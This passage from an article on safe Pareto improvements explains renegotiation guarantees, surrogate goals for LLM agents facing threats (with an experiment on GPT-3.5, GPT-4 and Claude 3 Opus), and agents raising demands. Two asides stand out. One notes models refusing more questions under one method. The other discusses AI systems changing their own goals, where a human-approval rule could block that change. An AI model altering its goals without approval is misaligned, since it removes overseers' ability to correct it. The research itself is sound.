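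DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, neither player loses on average by being willing to renegotiate this far. If both are willing, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could get from an efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, that is 1, the payoff from the other side's favourite slot. A coin toss between the two favourite slots would give each player 2 on average, twice the guaranteed amount.

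Offering more than the third slot could leave the first principal worse off. Suppose the second principal would have accepted the first slot, for a payoff of 1. If the first principal's program also offers the coin toss, the second principal can remove the first slot from its own list and get 2. The first principal then gets 2 instead of 3. Offering the third slot avoids this risk because it gives the second principal no more than accepting the first slot would.

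In divide-the-dollar, 100–0 and 0–100 are both efficient, so each player's lowest efficient share is zero. The guarantee therefore adds nothing, because each player already gets zero from an impasse. Two programs that both demand 60 might still renegotiate to 50–50, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they will. If the rules allowed only demands of 40 and 60, the guarantee would give each player at least 40 units.

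The guarantee matters most when failure is worse than surrender. If an impasse in divide-the-dollar also started a strike that cost each side 50, the guarantee would raise both payoffs from −50 to 0. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a more extreme example. Two agents bargain over the values of a future AI system. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both used renegotiating programs, they would make the same demands, but after a failure they would struggle for control without the device.

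DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players choose their programs independently, can read each other's code exactly, and will not face tougher bargaining because they are willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now writes that the algorithm behind the guarantee needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which encourages exploitation. An opponent that is sure of the fallback has little to lose by bargaining harder. The program could instead offer the fallback only to opponents that do not bargain harder, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that this works.

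### Surrogate goals

Some bargainers back their demands with threats of harm. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives its AI agent so that others will threaten something the principal does not care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

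*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob's agent to pull out of a local market. She could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. But Bob has made his agent care just as much about preventing her from burning $100 of her own money. Alice can threaten to do that instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

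If Bob's agent cares equally about both outcomes, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but that would change its behaviour towards people who don't know about the surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals do nothing for two agents in divide-the-dollar, whose failure costs them only the deal. There is no threatened harm to deflect.

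To test whether language models can adopt such a goal, Oesterheld and colleagues prepared 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or face damaging rumours. Each scenario also has a version with an equally costly threat to burn money, and one with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The aim was for a model to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers compared three main methods:

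- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step method asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step used a separate context, so the model did not see the original threat when it responded.

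Fine-tuning came closest to the aim, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question as usual. In 1,216 further scenarios where money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing and by more than 10 when they did not.

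Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

These models are old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A simple prompt might work much better with a current model. The experiment also tested only the target of the threats. No agent played Alice, so the results do not show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

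The models could only give in or refuse, so an equivalent response was easy to define. A real agent might respond to hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Bargaining over the improvement

Players who can make safe Pareto improvements may disagree about which one to adopt, just as parties may disagree about which bargaining rule to use. Among Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games in which both players could gain, both had the same favourite improvement 61% of the time with plain token games, 37% with payments, and 97% with new goals for representatives. Payments create more improvements, but they also let the players compete over who gets the gains.

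A dispute over how to improve on the original game starts from a better position than the original dispute, because players who fail to agree can still play the original game. They lose a possible gain and some time. But a player may turn down a modest improvement in the hope of a more favourable one, and holding out can prevent agreement for the same reasons as in the original dispute.

### Harder demands

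Token games preserve incentives only once the players know which game they are playing. If an agent expects an agreement to soften failure, it may raise its demand before the agreement takes effect. Suppose a demand of 50 units is certain to succeed and a demand of 60 has an 80% chance. Without an agreement, an impasse gives the agent nothing, so the larger demand is worth 48 on average and the agent asks for 50. If an agreement will give it 20 units after an impasse, the larger demand is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, and it asks for 60. The other side then gets either 40 or the fallback instead of 50, so it will refuse to sign if it foresees this.

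DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure the other side. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side joins the agreement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. For example, an agent might demand 60 from every opponent because it expects most of them to join, but it would have demanded 50 from a particular opponent if it had known that this opponent would not. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary.

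Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. A court that can check a payment still can't observe the demand an agent would have made without the agreement. Programs that can read each other's code might be able to verify the conditions. DiGiovanni also suggests that a principal could give its agent a surrogate goal and then leave all the bargaining to it, so that others would need to verify only the goal. The order probably matters, because an agent that already has the surrogate goal has a reason to avoid provoking threats against that goal, while a principal who sets the demands before adding the goal does not.

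Commitments the parties have already made can also block an improvement. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either system can verify what the other has done. If those commitments allow no exceptions, the successors can't adopt an improvement later. A developer could cause the same problem by accident. DiGiovanni's example is a rule that forbids an AI system to change its goals without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis if it couldn't reach anyone to approve the change.
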